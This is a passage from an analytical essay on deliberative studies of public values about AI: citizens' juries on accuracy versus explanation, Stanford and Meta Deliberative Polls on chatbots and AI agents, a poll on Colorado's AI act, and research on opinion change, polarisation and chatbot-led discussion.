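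A non-significant result also doesn't show that the domains are the same. About 99 people answered the accuracy and fairness question in each domain, so the 12-point gap between sentencing and hiring has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 24 points. It is very unlikely to be close to the 70-point gap between kidneys and criminal justice in the jurors' support for C. People may well put accuracy ahead of this kind of fairness in many domains, even if their ranking of accuracy and explanation changes a great deal from one domain to another. The fairness question's use of brunettes as the example may have made people more willing to favour accuracy, since favouritism over hair colour probably seems less serious than racial discrimination.

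### If accuracy and explanation don't conflict

Some experts reject the trade-off that the jurors faced. The ICO acknowledges the criticism that it is a false dichotomy, because highly accurate systems can be explained, even if this is harder. It also accepts that the juries may have put too much weight on accuracy. Some people from industry who discussed the results wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis themselves. Van der Veer and colleagues agree that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is nothing to trade off. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) argues that the findings might have been different if the juries had considered other forms of explanation.

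This objection affects some votes much more than others. A juror who chose C over A for kidneys valued a full explanation at less than 20 points of accuracy. We can't tell from her vote how much less, or which system she would want if the real gap were only two points. But a juror who chose A over C for criminal justice was willing to give up 20 points for a full explanation, so she would presumably give up two. With a smaller gap, the 15 votes for A in criminal justice would therefore stay the same, while the 64 votes for C in the two healthcare cases might change.

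Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set rules about explanation domain by domain instead of giving everyone a right to one in all circumstances. That seems reasonable where requiring an explanation makes a system much less accurate, but the votes don't support letting a hospital use an unexplained system when an explainable one would perform just as well.

The organisers could have got a more useful answer by asking jurors how many points of accuracy they would give up for a full explanation in each case. If the typical answer were three points for kidney transplants and fifteen for criminal justice, a designer could still use those figures after a new model changed the accuracy gap between explainable and unexplainable systems.

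## Deliberative Polls on chatbots and AI agents

Unlike the citizens' juries, a Deliberative Poll starts with a survey, so it can show how opinions changed. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several on AI since 2023. In at least three of them, a control group answered the surveys before and after the discussions without taking part, which provided a baseline for how much answers change without deliberation.

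The October 2023 forum, on what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users, has the most detailed results. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta sponsored the forum, and the Behavioral Insights Team, a research consultancy, helped design and run it.

The polling company YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each country and asked who wanted to take part. It invited 3,974 of those who were interested and assigned another 1,502 to the control group. The discussions took place online over a weekend. The briefing material gave background on the proposals and arguments for and against them. An advisory committee, whose members the report doesn't name, vetted this material and provided many of the experts.

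People rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). These ratings measure support for a policy, not weights, because a person can support as many proposals as she likes, while giving more weight to one value leaves less for the others. After the forum, 78% of Americans favoured letting chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could delete them. But 65% also favoured standardised responses that don't rely on user data, so at least 43% favoured both. The ratings still give some evidence about weights, because many proposals combine a benefit with a drawback and some pairs of proposals differ in only one condition.

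### Using people's chats without their knowledge

The clearest change concerned a proposal that chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience, even if the user is not informed". Before the forum, more Americans and Spaniards favoured this than opposed it. Afterwards, more opposed it:

| | In favour, before and after | Opposed, before and after | Change in participants' average rating | Change in control group's average rating | Difference between the changes |
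| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 41.6% → 30.2% | 42.6% → 56.9% | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 (p < 0.001) |
| Germany | 33.7% → 24.7% | 49.4% → 62.1% | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 44.9% → 37.9% | 36.2% → 47.2% | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 (p < 0.05) |
| United States | 43.7% → 34.0% | 35.7% → 51.8% | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 (p < 0.01) |

Neither country began with a majority in favour, because many people were in the middle or didn't know. Opposition rose from under half to over half in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but stayed just under half in Spain.

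The last column is the best estimate of the forum's effect. American controls, who received no briefing and held no discussions, also became less favourable, so nearly two-fifths of the fall among American participants would probably have happened without the forum. In Germany, the share was about half. The first survey, or something in the news, may have started people thinking about the subject.

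It would be a mistake to conclude that deliberation worked in Spain but not in Germany. The estimated effects are almost the same size, at −0.49 and −0.46, and happen to fall on either side of the significance threshold. (The report also marks the fall among Spanish participants as highly significant in one table and leaves it unmarked in another. That is probably a slip, since it marks smaller Spanish changes as significant.)

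The report gives only net changes. At least 16% of American participants must have switched between opposed, in favour, in the middle and unsure, but the real share could be much higher. Some of the new opponents may have had no opinion before, since the share of Americans who answered "don't know" fell from 10.4% to 3.9%.

### What moved and what did not

The next table gives average ratings for this proposal and others that set personalisation or a humanlike manner against privacy or honesty. The figure in brackets is the participants' change minus the control group's, and † marks differences significant at the 5% level.

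| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| use past chats even if the user doesn't know | 5.08 → 4.02 (−1.15†) | 4.14 → 3.23 (−0.46) | 5.04 → 4.34 (−0.49†) | 5.11 → 4.15 (−0.60†) |
| use past chats if the user knows | 7.88 → 7.76 (+0.05) | 7.35 → 7.10 (−0.39) | 7.17 → 7.67 (+0.90†) | 6.87 → 6.96 (0.00) |
| use past chats if the user knows and can see and delete them | 7.95 → 8.27 (+0.57†) | 7.60 → 7.84 (+0.33) | 7.32 → 8.15 (+0.99†) | 6.98 → 7.50 (+0.51†) |
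| use online activity to personalise | 7.01 → 6.73 (−0.16) | 4.04 → 3.92 (−0.11) | 5.74 → 5.88 (+0.24) | 5.18 → 5.07 (−0.04) |
| use online activity with the user's permission | 8.09 → 7.95 (+0.22) | 5.81 → 6.01 (+0.12) | 6.99 → 7.26 (+0.27) | 6.58 → 6.78 (+0.23) |
| give standardised responses that don't rely on user data | 6.16 → 6.88 (+0.51†) | 5.82 → 6.17 (+0.39) | 6.12 → 6.26 (+0.18) | 6.65 → 6.78 (+0.39) |
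| be as humanlike as possible even if the user doesn't know | 3.94 → 3.32 (−0.52†) | 2.76 → 2.07 (−0.19) | 3.20 → 2.78 (−0.23) | 3.30 → 2.76 (−0.42) |
| be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 6.14 → 6.54 (+0.24) | 5.91 → 5.96 (+0.30) | 5.38 → 6.27 (+0.70†) | 5.56 → 5.66 (−0.30) |

Support for the secret use of chats fell, but ratings for the use of online activity hardly moved in any country. Participants seem to have reacted to the secrecy in particular, since a general increase in concern about privacy should have lowered support for both. The proposal about online activity doesn't say whether users would know about it, so participants could assume they would.

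Transparency didn't always gain support either. Participants also chose how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot. Among Americans, support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19%, while support for a single notice at registration rose from 30% to 39%, and for periodic reminders from 27% to 37%. The group that turned against the secret use of chats also turned against constant reminders. Whether it rose or fell, a general rating of transparency's importance would not have shown designers both changes.

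Support for the proposal that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible without the user's knowledge fell significantly among participants in all four countries, but only in Brazil was the fall significantly larger than in the control group. Without the control groups, the results in all four countries would look like strong evidence that deliberation changed minds.

Opinion in Spain and Germany moved in opposite directions when participants were asked simply whether chatbots should be humanlike. During the forum, support in Spain rose from 38% to 54% and opposition fell from 41% to 33%. In Germany, support fell from 42% to 40% and opposition rose from 37% to 45%. The report gives no control-group figures for this question, so we can't tell how much of either change came from the forum.

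Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on 36 proposals in four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty are significant at the 5% level, and about seven would be expected to be if the forum had no effect. Opinion changed detectably on 22 of the 36 proposals in at least one country, but in each country most proposals showed no detectable change. Chang and colleagues call these unchanged opinions considered judgements too, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against. That applies to participants who weighed the arguments, but someone who ignored the discussion would also give the same answer twice, and an unchanged average can hide individual changes that cancel out.

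### How far to trust the control groups

Subtracting the control group's change works best when both groups start at the same score. On the secret use of chats, American participants and controls started at 5.11 and 5.14, and the Spanish groups at 5.04 and 5.07. Brazilian participants started 0.67 below their controls and then moved further away, so an unusually low first answer is unlikely to explain their fall.

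The German results are harder to interpret because participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals at the start. The largest German effect, +1.01, was for a proposal that chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations. Support rose from 5.32 to 5.80 among participants and fell from 6.02 to 5.49 among controls, so more than half of the apparent effect comes from a fall among people who had discussed nothing. If the starting difference was only due to chance, the final gap of 0.31 is a better estimate of the effect.

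In another case, the effect comes almost entirely from a change in the control group. German participants' support for letting people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without the other person knowing fell by only 0.12, while support among controls fell by 0.57. Participants therefore show a significant gain of 0.45 relative to controls. It would be odd to tell a designer that deliberation made Germans more tolerant of this, because participants ended up slightly less tolerant than before.

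Only 39% of the people invited to the forum completed it, compared with 74% of the control group. Both groups came from people who had said they were interested, which makes them more comparable, but someone who spends a weekend at a forum may be more willing to change her mind than someone who only fills in a second survey. The report's t-tests also treat participants as independent, though people in the same small group heard the same arguments and may have changed their views in similar ways, so the p-values probably understate the uncertainty.

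Chang and colleagues say the results generalise to each country's population, since the samples were weighted by age, gender and education. That seems too confident, because this weighting doesn't correct for an interest in AI. Participants made up about 9% of the people YouGov first surveyed, and around 60% of them had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

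### What the ratings imply about weights

Support for a proposal can fall for several reasons. A participant may have decided that privacy matters more, or learned that the loss of privacy is larger, or personalisation less useful, than she thought. Two of the proposals about past chats help narrow down the reason, because they differ only in whether the user knows.

Suppose a person's support depends on how much she expects to gain from personalisation, $G$, and how bad she thinks it is to use someone's chats secretly, $L$. If $w_G$ and $w_L$ are the weights she gives to each, and $a$ is where she would otherwise put herself on the scale, then:

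$$\text{support if the user knows} = a + w_G G$$

$$\text{support if the user doesn't know} = a + w_G G - w_L L$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $w_L L$. The gain from personalisation cancels out, so a change of mind about how useful personalisation is can't affect the gap between the two ratings. Here is that gap in points on the support scale:

| | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Participants' change minus controls' change |
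| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 2.80 → 3.74 | 1.82 → 1.55 | +1.21 |
| Germany | 3.21 → 3.87 | 2.42 → 3.01 | +0.07 |
| Spain | 2.13 → 3.33 | 2.15 → 1.97 | +1.38 |
| United States | 1.76 → 2.81 | 2.04 → 2.50 | +0.59 |

In every country except Germany, the effect of telling users on support grew more among forum participants than among the controls. The report doesn't test whether this difference is statistically significant, which would require each person's pair of answers.

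Closer reading could explain part of the increase. A respondent who skims a long survey may give two nearly identical proposals the same rating, then notice the difference once her group has discussed it. Something like this probably happened in Brazil with two proposals about drawing perspectives from a user's national organisations. One applied regardless of those organisations' human rights records, and the other made an exception for perspectives inconsistent with human rights. Brazilians rated them 6.17 and 6.23 before the forum, and 5.42 and 6.41 after it. It's hard to believe that human rights made almost no difference to them beforehand.

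If closer reading were the whole explanation, the gaps between other similar pairs should have grown by about the same proportion. But among Americans, the gap for past chats grew by 60%, compared with 22% for asking permission to use online activity, 28% for telling users about a humanlike chatbot, and 9% for telling the other person about a chatbot's help in a relationship. Something about the secret use of chats seems to have mattered more to Americans after the forum.

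That something could still be $L$ rather than $w_L$. A participant might have learned how much a chatbot can infer from months of conversations, which would make secrecy look worse even if she cared about it as much as before. The ratings only let us infer the product $w_L L$. This is the attribute range problem again, because the proposals don't specify what the company would do with the chats. Participants did learn some facts. The share of Americans who could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from 34% to 50%, although the quiz had no question about what happens to people's data.

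The same method gives a rough value for letting users see and delete their chats. After the forum, adding this option to a proposal that already told users the company was using their chats raised American support by 0.54 points, compared with 2.81 points for telling them. In all four countries, telling users raised support between five and about seven times as much as adding the option to see and delete chats. These ratios can't serve as fixed weights because the two safeguards interact, since users can't delete chats they don't know the company is using. Support for the proposal with notice was also already between 7 and 8 out of 10, which left less room for deletion to raise it.

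### Two forums on AI agents

In October 2024, the lab and Meta held a Deliberative Poll on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants considered how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, and 1,033 formed a control group.

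The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports the findings in words rather than numbers. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, and favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. The lab says people supported memory "especially if" there was transparency and user control, while Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* says "as long as". The lab's wording implies that people would accept an agent that remembered their conversations without those safeguards, though less happily, while Meta's implies that they might reject it. To know which is right, a designer would need participants' ratings of such an agent with and without the safeguards.

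Neither account gives ratings from before the forum or from the control group, so they show what people favoured at the end but not what deliberation changed. The 2024 forum also isn't a retest of the 2023 one, because it took place in different countries and concerned a different product.

In the November 2025 forum, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. The forum also involved six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, those who vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of the reviewers also answered participants' questions.

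Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. But they were more open to agents in high-stakes areas if there were privacy safeguards or user controls, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted an agent to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently prioritized knowing when they were dealing with an agent.

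An agent that has to wait for approval before moving money leaves the most important decision with the user, so the finding on approval does not necessarily show a willingness to trade control for convenience. Someone who gives control a very high weight could easily accept such an agent while rejecting one that acts alone. Her answer shows that approval matters, but not how much inconvenience she would accept to keep it. She might gladly approve one bank transfer a month but stop using the agent if it asked her forty times a day.

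The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the problem as a trade-off among convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight. To measure it, a survey would have to specify how many approvals each version requires and what errors those approvals prevent.

Neither the lab's announcement nor Meta's account of the 2025 forum mentions a control group or gives before-and-after figures. The lab describes the results as a durable guide in a fast-moving field, but only a later survey could show that they are durable. The lab has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

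A separate forum on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, suggests that people can agree on a value but disagree about who should enforce it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that 300 Americans and 250 Indians strongly supported giving users control over what their devices record. But Americans preferred to let individuals decide how to use the devices in public places, while Indians slightly preferred government rules, a difference that a single weight for user control would not capture.

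### The deliberation on Colorado's law

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Deliberative Poll on regulation instead of product design. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the poll was about the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covered algorithms that help make decisions about people, not generative AI. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

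The lab's description covers the poll's design and topics but not its results. The sample sizes limit what the poll could detect. If opinion on a proposal is about evenly split, a difference between the 52 Coloradans and their controls in the final survey would have to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. For the national groups, it would have to be about 9 points. Accounting for each person's first answer would help, but the poll could still miss a moderate change of mind in Colorado. For comparison, opposition to the secret use of chats rose by 16 points among Americans in 2023, before adjusting for the control group.

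Colorado's governor signed a substantial revision of the law in May 2026, before the original act had taken effect, according to ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026). According to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, the new version drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, and relies more on disclosure. It takes effect in January 2027.

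Support for the original act as a whole would therefore be poor evidence of support for the revised one. Some people may have accepted weak disclosure rules because companies also had to assess risks, and others may have accepted the risk assessments because the act also required disclosure. Ratings of the separate duties would be more useful, though these could also depend on which other duties were in the package.

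### Who chose the questions

Companies with a commercial interest in the answers commissioned most of these forums. For the 2023 forum, Meta chose four countries where it has many users. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's forums were meant to collect public input on questions about the company's products. Balanced briefing material doesn't rule out commercial influence, because organisers can present both sides of every proposal fairly and still leave out the proposals a company would least like to discuss.

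Several of the 2023 proposals concerned whether chatbots should use people's data to improve their experience, but none of the 36 in the comparison with the control group covered advertising or training new models on people's conversations. Someone may support using her chats to give her better answers but strongly oppose using them to choose which adverts she sees, so a high rating for personalisation shouldn't count as permission for both.

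The wording also favours certain answers. The proposals say that past chats would be used to offer "the best user experience", which presents the benefit as a fact but leaves people to imagine the drawbacks. "Standardised" was also used differently in the two forums. In 2023, it described responses that don't rely on user data, and 65% of American participants favoured them after deliberating. In 2025, standardised agents were the alternative to culturally tailored ones, and participants in both countries preferred the tailored ones. A person could consistently give both answers, because she might want an agent that respects her culture without tracking her online. But Meta could cite the 2025 result as support for personalisation, and a privacy campaigner could cite the 2023 result as opposition to it.

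Meta interprets the 2024 results as broad support for "a vision for personalized AI" and connects them with its own hopes for personal superintelligence. But participants approved particular features under particular conditions, which is much narrower support than Meta describes.

There are good reasons to doubt that Meta's sponsorship biased the results. The lab directs the method and publishes results that companies may not like. The clearest shift in 2023 was against using people's chats secretly, which a briefing slanted towards Meta would be unlikely to produce. The share of people who thought AI had a positive impact did rise, from 50% to 54% among Americans and from 66% to 75% among Spaniards. But the report gives no control-group figures for this question, so the rise isn't good evidence that the forum changed people's views, let alone that it was biased.

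The organisers have added safeguards over time. After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results and to support independent researchers evaluating the data. The lab planned calls with past participants to explain what had happened to their input. In 2025, six companies were involved, which made it harder for any one of them to set the agenda. The organisers also named some of the people who vetted the briefing, so outsiders could judge whether those people were likely to disagree with each other.

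In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, makes the organisers' broader case, arguing that small groups inside companies usually write the rules for AI behaviour in private. A forum on a company's own questions is better than no public input. The company can learn which of its options people would accept, though a regulator would also want to know about the options the company left out.

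Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr have compared deliberative projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Living Library, their technical paper covers why each company commissioned its project, its remit, how the deliberation worked and what came of it. The remit is especially important because most of the safeguards apply only after someone has chosen the questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* that the companies would gather feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering", which suggests that the industry's concerns shaped the agenda from the start.

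Forum participants choose what to ask experts, but the organisers write the proposals they rate in advance. The lab could let consumer groups, or participants from an earlier forum, add some proposals before the first survey. If one of these had covered training models on private chats, the 2023 ratings would show whether people supported this as well as personalisation.

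## Whether information or discussion changes opinions, and whether the change lasts

The forums on AI combined a briefing with discussion, and they measured support for policies rather than value weights. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999), in *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, studied discussion without a briefing and came closer to measuring weights. They asked 60 patients in York how much various personal characteristics should count in setting health-care priorities, both before and after the patients discussed it.

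### Health-care priorities before and after discussion

The researchers wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen patients of two general practices. Of the 207 willing to come, 60 took part, in ten groups of five to seven. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, for about two hours. Two moderators kept the discussion going but supplied no facts, and the groups worked through hypothetical choices between patients.

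The questionnaire listed 21 characteristics, such as being old, being disabled or smoking. For each one, people said whether it should give a patient much more, more, the same, less or much less priority. These are importance ratings, because the questions didn't specify how heavily someone smoked or how much another patient would lose by waiting.

At the start, about half the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. By the end, many of them wanted these patients treated like everyone else, and the change was statistically significant for all three groups. Support for favouring the elderly also fell. Across the list, 105 answers changed from higher or lower priority to "the same", and only 17 changed in the other direction.

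People changed 22% of their answers. That figure alone is weak evidence that opinions shifted, because the kidney study suggests that answers to a hard question can differ this often between two surveys even when nobody has learned anything. The direction of the changes is much better evidence. Random errors at a constant rate would move about as many answers away from "the same" as towards it, so a ratio of six to one suggests a real shift.

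Another question was about people who are largely responsible for their own illness. Before the discussions, 40 of the 60 participants wanted such people to have the same priority as others, and afterwards 39 did. But 18 participants (30%) had changed their answer. Nine moved from the same priority to lower, six moved from lower to the same, and three no longer wanted higher priority.

The general and specific answers also agreed more closely by the end. At first, only 17 people wanted lower priority for patients responsible for their own illness, yet about half wanted it for smokers, presumably because they blamed smokers for their illnesses. Judging from the final answers, which Dolan and colleagues break down by smoking habit, about 19 people still wanted lower priority for smokers and 22 for heavy drinkers, compared with 21 for patients responsible for their own illness in general. The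 discussion may have led people to apply one principle consistently, although similar totals don't prove that the same people gave matching answers.

Another possible explanation is that participants sympathized with the smokers in their groups. The same percentages imply that about 15 participants smoked, so a typical group had one or two smokers. It is harder to give smokers lower priority after spending four hours with one. People filled in the final questionnaire individually, which limits direct pressure but not sympathy. It isn't obvious whether that sympathy is a bias or a good reason to change one's mind.

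The study describes no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the questions twice. The groups also seem to have discussed priorities in general before anyone filled in the first questionnaire. If so, the first answers were not entirely spontaneous, and the study may understate how much discussion changed people's answers.

### Separating the briefing from the discussion

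The York patients changed their answers with hardly any new information. By contrast, Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that the attitudes of an Australian citizens' jury changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. The jury spent four days in January 2000 considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through World Heritage rainforest in Queensland. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of the change during the information phase to "deliberation within", the private thinking people do as they take in evidence. Landemore and Mercier, in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, note that critics of deliberative democracy cite this work to argue that talking changes minds less than private reflection does.

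The order of the phases makes that conclusion doubtful. Suppose 100 jurors hold views that good arguments could change, and each phase persuades half of those who haven't yet changed their minds. The first phase will persuade 50 jurors and the second will persuade 25, whether the briefing or the discussion comes first. When a jury hears the evidence first and discusses it later, we can't tell whether the first phase changed more minds because it was more persuasive or because it came first. Jurors may also have talked to each other over lunch during the information phase.

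Exposure to information did not predict attitude change at a 2002 Deliberative Poll on a bill of rights, according to *Citizen participation in a deliberative poll* (2007). Neither did feeling fairly treated or identifying as a participant. But everyone at a Deliberative Poll receives much the same briefing, so exposure may have varied too little for the study to detect an effect.

Randomising the order of topics allows a better comparison. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) did this at a Deliberative Poll in the New Haven area of Connecticut. Half the participants began with a proposal to expand the local airport, and half with a proposal for towns to share tax revenue. Everyone had signed up for the same event and had access to the same reading. After the first session, each half had deliberated on only one topic, so each could serve as a control group for the other. The sessions changed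 opinions about revenue sharing, which few residents had thought about, much more than opinions about the airport, which was already a well-known local dispute.

Even this design does not fully isolate the effect of discussion, because participants in a Deliberative Poll also question experts. Its results suggest that the effect of a session depends on how much people have already thought about the subject. Few people have thought hard about how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, so their value weights for AI systems probably resemble opinions on revenue sharing more than opinions on the airport.

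### When the opinion moves but the value doesn't

In experiments published in 2004, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault gave some people an argument for one side of a policy question and gave others arguments for both sides. People's answers matched the values they already held more closely when they heard both sides than when they heard only one.

The additive model shows how this can happen. Suppose one user gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and usefulness 0.3, and another user has the opposite weights. They answer a survey question about whether a chatbot should store their conversations, which would make it as useful as possible but remove all privacy. Both may say yes if the question mentions only usefulness, and no if it mentions only privacy. If it mentions both, the first user says no and the second says yes.

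The first user changes her answer from yes to no when the question changes from one-sided to balanced, but her weights stay the same. A survey that tracked only her support for the policy would record a reversal. The two users also go from full agreement to full disagreement, because they now answer according to their own values instead of the question's wording.

The one-sided wording of the 2023 forum's proposal on the secret use of past chats may have kept some people from thinking about privacy when they first answered. Some of the later fall in support could have come from people who had always cared about privacy.

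The Australian jury may have followed a similar pattern. The researchers measured the jurors' beliefs and values at three points and asked them to rank five options for the road before and after the jury. Beliefs and values changed comparatively little, while the rankings changed dramatically. The sizes of these changes are hard to compare exactly because rankings and beliefs are measured on different scales. A small change in belief can also easily reverse the order of two nearly tied options.

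Values can also change, as they did when Maio and Olson's participants analysed their reasons for them. To distinguish a change in values from a change in policy opinions alone, a study would have to ask for both weights and policy opinions before and after the briefing, with the same attribute ranges each time. If the weights stay the same and the policy opinions fit them better afterwards, people have worked out what their values imply. If the weights change, either the briefing has changed people's values or people understood the weighting question better the second time.

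### Changing places or moving together

Neither net change nor gross change shows whether people moved together or changed places. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, wanted to know how far deliberation changes people's positions relative to each other, which they call opinion mixing. They measured it with a statistic called Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every possible pair of participants:

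$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order both times} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. If they all drop by one point, or all move halfway to the group's average, their order stays the same and $\tau$ is 1. If only the first two people swap ratings, five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the second set of ratings is unrelated to the first, $\tau$ is close to 0.

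The researchers applied this to two forums that Stanford's lab had run with Meta, a 2022 forum on safety in the metaverse and the 2023 forum on chatbots. The 2022 forum had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls across 32 countries. The share of reversed pairs in the table equals $(1-\tau)/2$.

| Forum | Group | Median $\tau$ | Pairs that reversed | Questions on which opinions spread out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
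| 2022 | Participants | 0.248 | 38% | 28 of 71 |
| 2022 | Controls | 0.296 | 35% | 2 of 71 |
| 2023 | Participants | 0.327 | 34% | 4 of 44 |
| 2023 | Controls | 0.385 | 31% | 1 of 44 |

Participants changed places more than controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. The effect is very consistent but small, as deliberation reversed only about two or three extra pairs in every hundred. About a third of pairs reversed among controls, who had discussed nothing, and completely random answers would reverse half.

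Not all of that third reflects changes of mind. Many people give the same rating on an 11-point scale, and Goyal and colleagues broke ties at random, in the same way in both surveys. Two people who tie in one survey but not the other have an even chance of counting as a reversal. The calculation also appears to pool people from different countries. If Brazilians as a group become less supportive and Germans don't, many Brazilian–German pairs can reverse even if the order within each country stays the same.

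Goyal and colleagues suggest that a change in the order of people's opinions, from least to most supportive, is a sign of genuine reconsideration, whereas people who merely conform would drift together towards the middle. But people discuss proposals in separate small rooms, and conformity within those rooms can also change the order across the whole event. If two people start with the same view, and one joins a supportive room and the other a hostile one, conformity will push them apart and change their positions relative to many other people.

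Their third dataset, from a 2021 event at which 617 people from American colleges discussed political and economic reforms, suggests that opinion change depends partly on what people say in the room. A language model scored each statement from 0 for opposing a proposal to 2 for supporting it. When a room's average score was one point higher, its average opinion shifted 1.60 points further in favour on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who said nothing about the proposal, the difference was 1.19 points, so the link does not come only from speakers announcing changes they had already made.

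The link was stronger in rooms where people justified their statements more, which fits the idea that good reasons persuade people. But statements counted as well justified if they included examples or anecdotes, so a vivid story about one person could score highly. The event also had no control group, and Goyal and colleagues say the associations can't be read as causal.

### Whether discussion makes people more extreme

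The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that when like-minded people deliberate, they end up with more extreme versions of their original view. Members of such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. If this happened in every discussion, deliberation would exaggerate people's initial value weights instead of improving them. But the evidence across formats is mixed, and Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers that split about evenly between those reporting more polarisation after deliberation and those reporting less.

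Deliberative Polls try to avoid the problem by assigning people to groups at random and giving them arguments on both sides. A severe test came in September 2019, when 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room, discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, classified 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of each party was on the same side as its extremes.

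After the weekend, the two parties' averages were significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. Some narrowing was likely on a second survey anyway, because the proposals were chosen for their extreme first answers, and random error will have exaggerated some of those. But this effect can explain little of the narrowing, because a control group of 844 people answered the same questions and hardly changed.

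The parties may not have met in the middle, since they count as closer even if both moved in the same direction and one moved further. Sunstein's claim was about groups of like-minded people, so this result doesn't refute it. It shows that the effect he described isn't inevitable when groups are mixed and someone has prepared the case for each side. A company that invited its most enthusiastic users to discuss how its chatbot should behave would have much more reason to worry about that effect.

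The results from the Meta forums are harder to interpret. Opinions became more spread out on 39% of the questions in 2022, compared with 3% in the control group. Some of this could be Sunstein's effect in groups that happened to lean one way, or it could come from people working out what their own values imply, like the two users who agreed until they heard both arguments. The spread of opinion alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

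A direct test of polarisation is whether rooms that started out in favour of a proposal moved further in favour. In the 2021 event, among rooms that voiced the same level of support, a room that began one point more favourable than another moved 0.46 points less in favour. This seems to count against polarisation, but the overall effect of a room's starting lean remains unclear, because a more favourable room would probably also voice more support, which was associated with movement in favour.

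Goyal and colleagues also report that participants with extreme opinions moved towards the average slightly more than controls did. Their measure, which they call stance softening, is the correlation between a person's first answer and her later change, with the sign reversed. It rises automatically when people change places more. If the spread of opinion stays the same and $r$ is the correlation between first and second answers, the measure equals:

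$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

Anything that lowers $r$, including careless answering, therefore counts as softening. The extra softening among participants was only 0.019 in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023, and most of it may be the extra reordering measured another way.

The control groups in both forums also cast some doubt on the York study. Their opinions drew closer together on nearly every question, although they only answered the questions twice. Some of the York patients' shift towards giving everyone the same priority may also have come from answering twice.

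### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether information and conversation from a chatbot change opinions in the same way as deliberation with other citizens. The study recruited 4,088 people in the United States and used 65 proposals from four earlier Deliberative Polls. About half came from the 2023 forum on chatbots, and the rest from America in One Room and two later events in that series.

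Each participant rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six language models, then rated the proposals again. The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

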